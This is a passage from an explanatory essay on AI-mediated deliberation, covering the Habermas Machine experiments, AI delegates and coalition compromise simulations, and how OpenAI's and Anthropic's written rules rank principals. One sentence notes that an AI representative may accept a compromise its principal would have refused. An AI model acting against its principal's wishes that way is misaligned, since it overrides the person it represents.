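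An earlier system from 2022 used predicted approval levels instead of rankings. Its designers tried objectives ranging from the participants' total approval to the approval of the least satisfied participant alone. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that rankings avoid comparing the strength of different people's preferences and make it harder to gain by exaggerating. The election respects unanimity among the predicted ballots, as every standard voting rule does, but it doesn't require everyone to accept the winning statement.

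Tessler and colleagues compared the system with people by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. Mediators earned a bonus for every statement their group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system beats an experienced mediator.

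In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. After the discussions, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side of the question rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set of groups. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't move closer together. Even with mediation, most groups had at least one dissenter, who could have blocked a decision under a unanimity constraint.

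Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the statements favoured the majority. They converted the texts into numbers and measured how close each statement was to either side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 29% in the first statements. Their weight rose to 36% in the statements revised after participants' criticisms. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

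A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

A participant gives up nothing by endorsing a statement. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that someone may endorse a statement as a fair account of the discussion without agreeing with all of it. Such an endorsement is much weaker than consent to a policy that could leave the participant worse off. The system also doesn't check facts, so it can produce a consensus based on a shared mistake, or possibly a spurious consensus.

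*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several critics who object to the goal of consensus itself. Volpe argues that Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximize agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the voting rule all reflect choices about what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply in part that a group statement can describe a disagreement instead of hiding it, but the system still picks its statements by predicted approval.

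### AI delegates and compromise texts

Participants in the Habermas Machine still have to read, write and return for each round. *Habermolt* (2026) treats their limited attention as the main obstacle to larger discussions and delegates the deliberation to AI representatives. This removes most of the effort, but a representative may accept a compromise its principal would have refused.

In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon simulate a similar process, in which agents write a shared text such as a community's constitution. Each agent starts with an ideal text. An AI mediator repeatedly picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise between their texts, giving more weight to the larger coalition. In the simplest version, each agent applies an improvement constraint, accepting a proposal only if it is closer to the agent's ideal than the status quo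 is.

The process stops when a large enough coalition has formed. Briman and colleagues allow the threshold to be a majority, a supermajority or everyone. If everyone had to agree, the agents' improvement constraints would add up to a unanimity constraint. The simulations use a simple majority, so nearly half of the agents may prefer the status quo to the winning text. Some agents can also accept proposals that are worse for them than the status quo, as a simple model of altruism. The simulated texts were at most 15 words long, so the agents had far less to negotiate than they would with a real constitution.

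### Developers' written rules

AI developers also write down how a model should treat the different parties it serves. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command: OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. A lower-ranking party can change only what the higher ones leave open. If a company tells its customer-service assistant to discuss only its products, a customer can't overrule that.

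Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses the word "principals" for Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. It generally gives them more trust in that order, though not as a strict ranking. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against users' basic interests. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. Operators can't remove these protections, so they work somewhat like a minimum guarantee for users.

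The constitution also comes fairly close to asking for conduct that all sides could accept. Where ethical traditions disagree, it asks Claude to emphasize cooperation, compromise and behaviour that a wide range of people would find acceptable. This is a guide to judgment rather than a strict constraint, because it sets no baseline, doesn't specify how many people must find the conduct acceptable, and gives none of them a veto.

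A ranking also doesn't resolve conflicts between principals of the same rank, such as two users, Ann and Bob, who give a shared assistant conflicting instructions. Anthropic's constitution lets the operator give each user authority over particular matters, as an employer might put one person in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its budget. This works when someone above the users can divide the authority between them. Two states sharing an AI as equals would have to agree on the division themselves.
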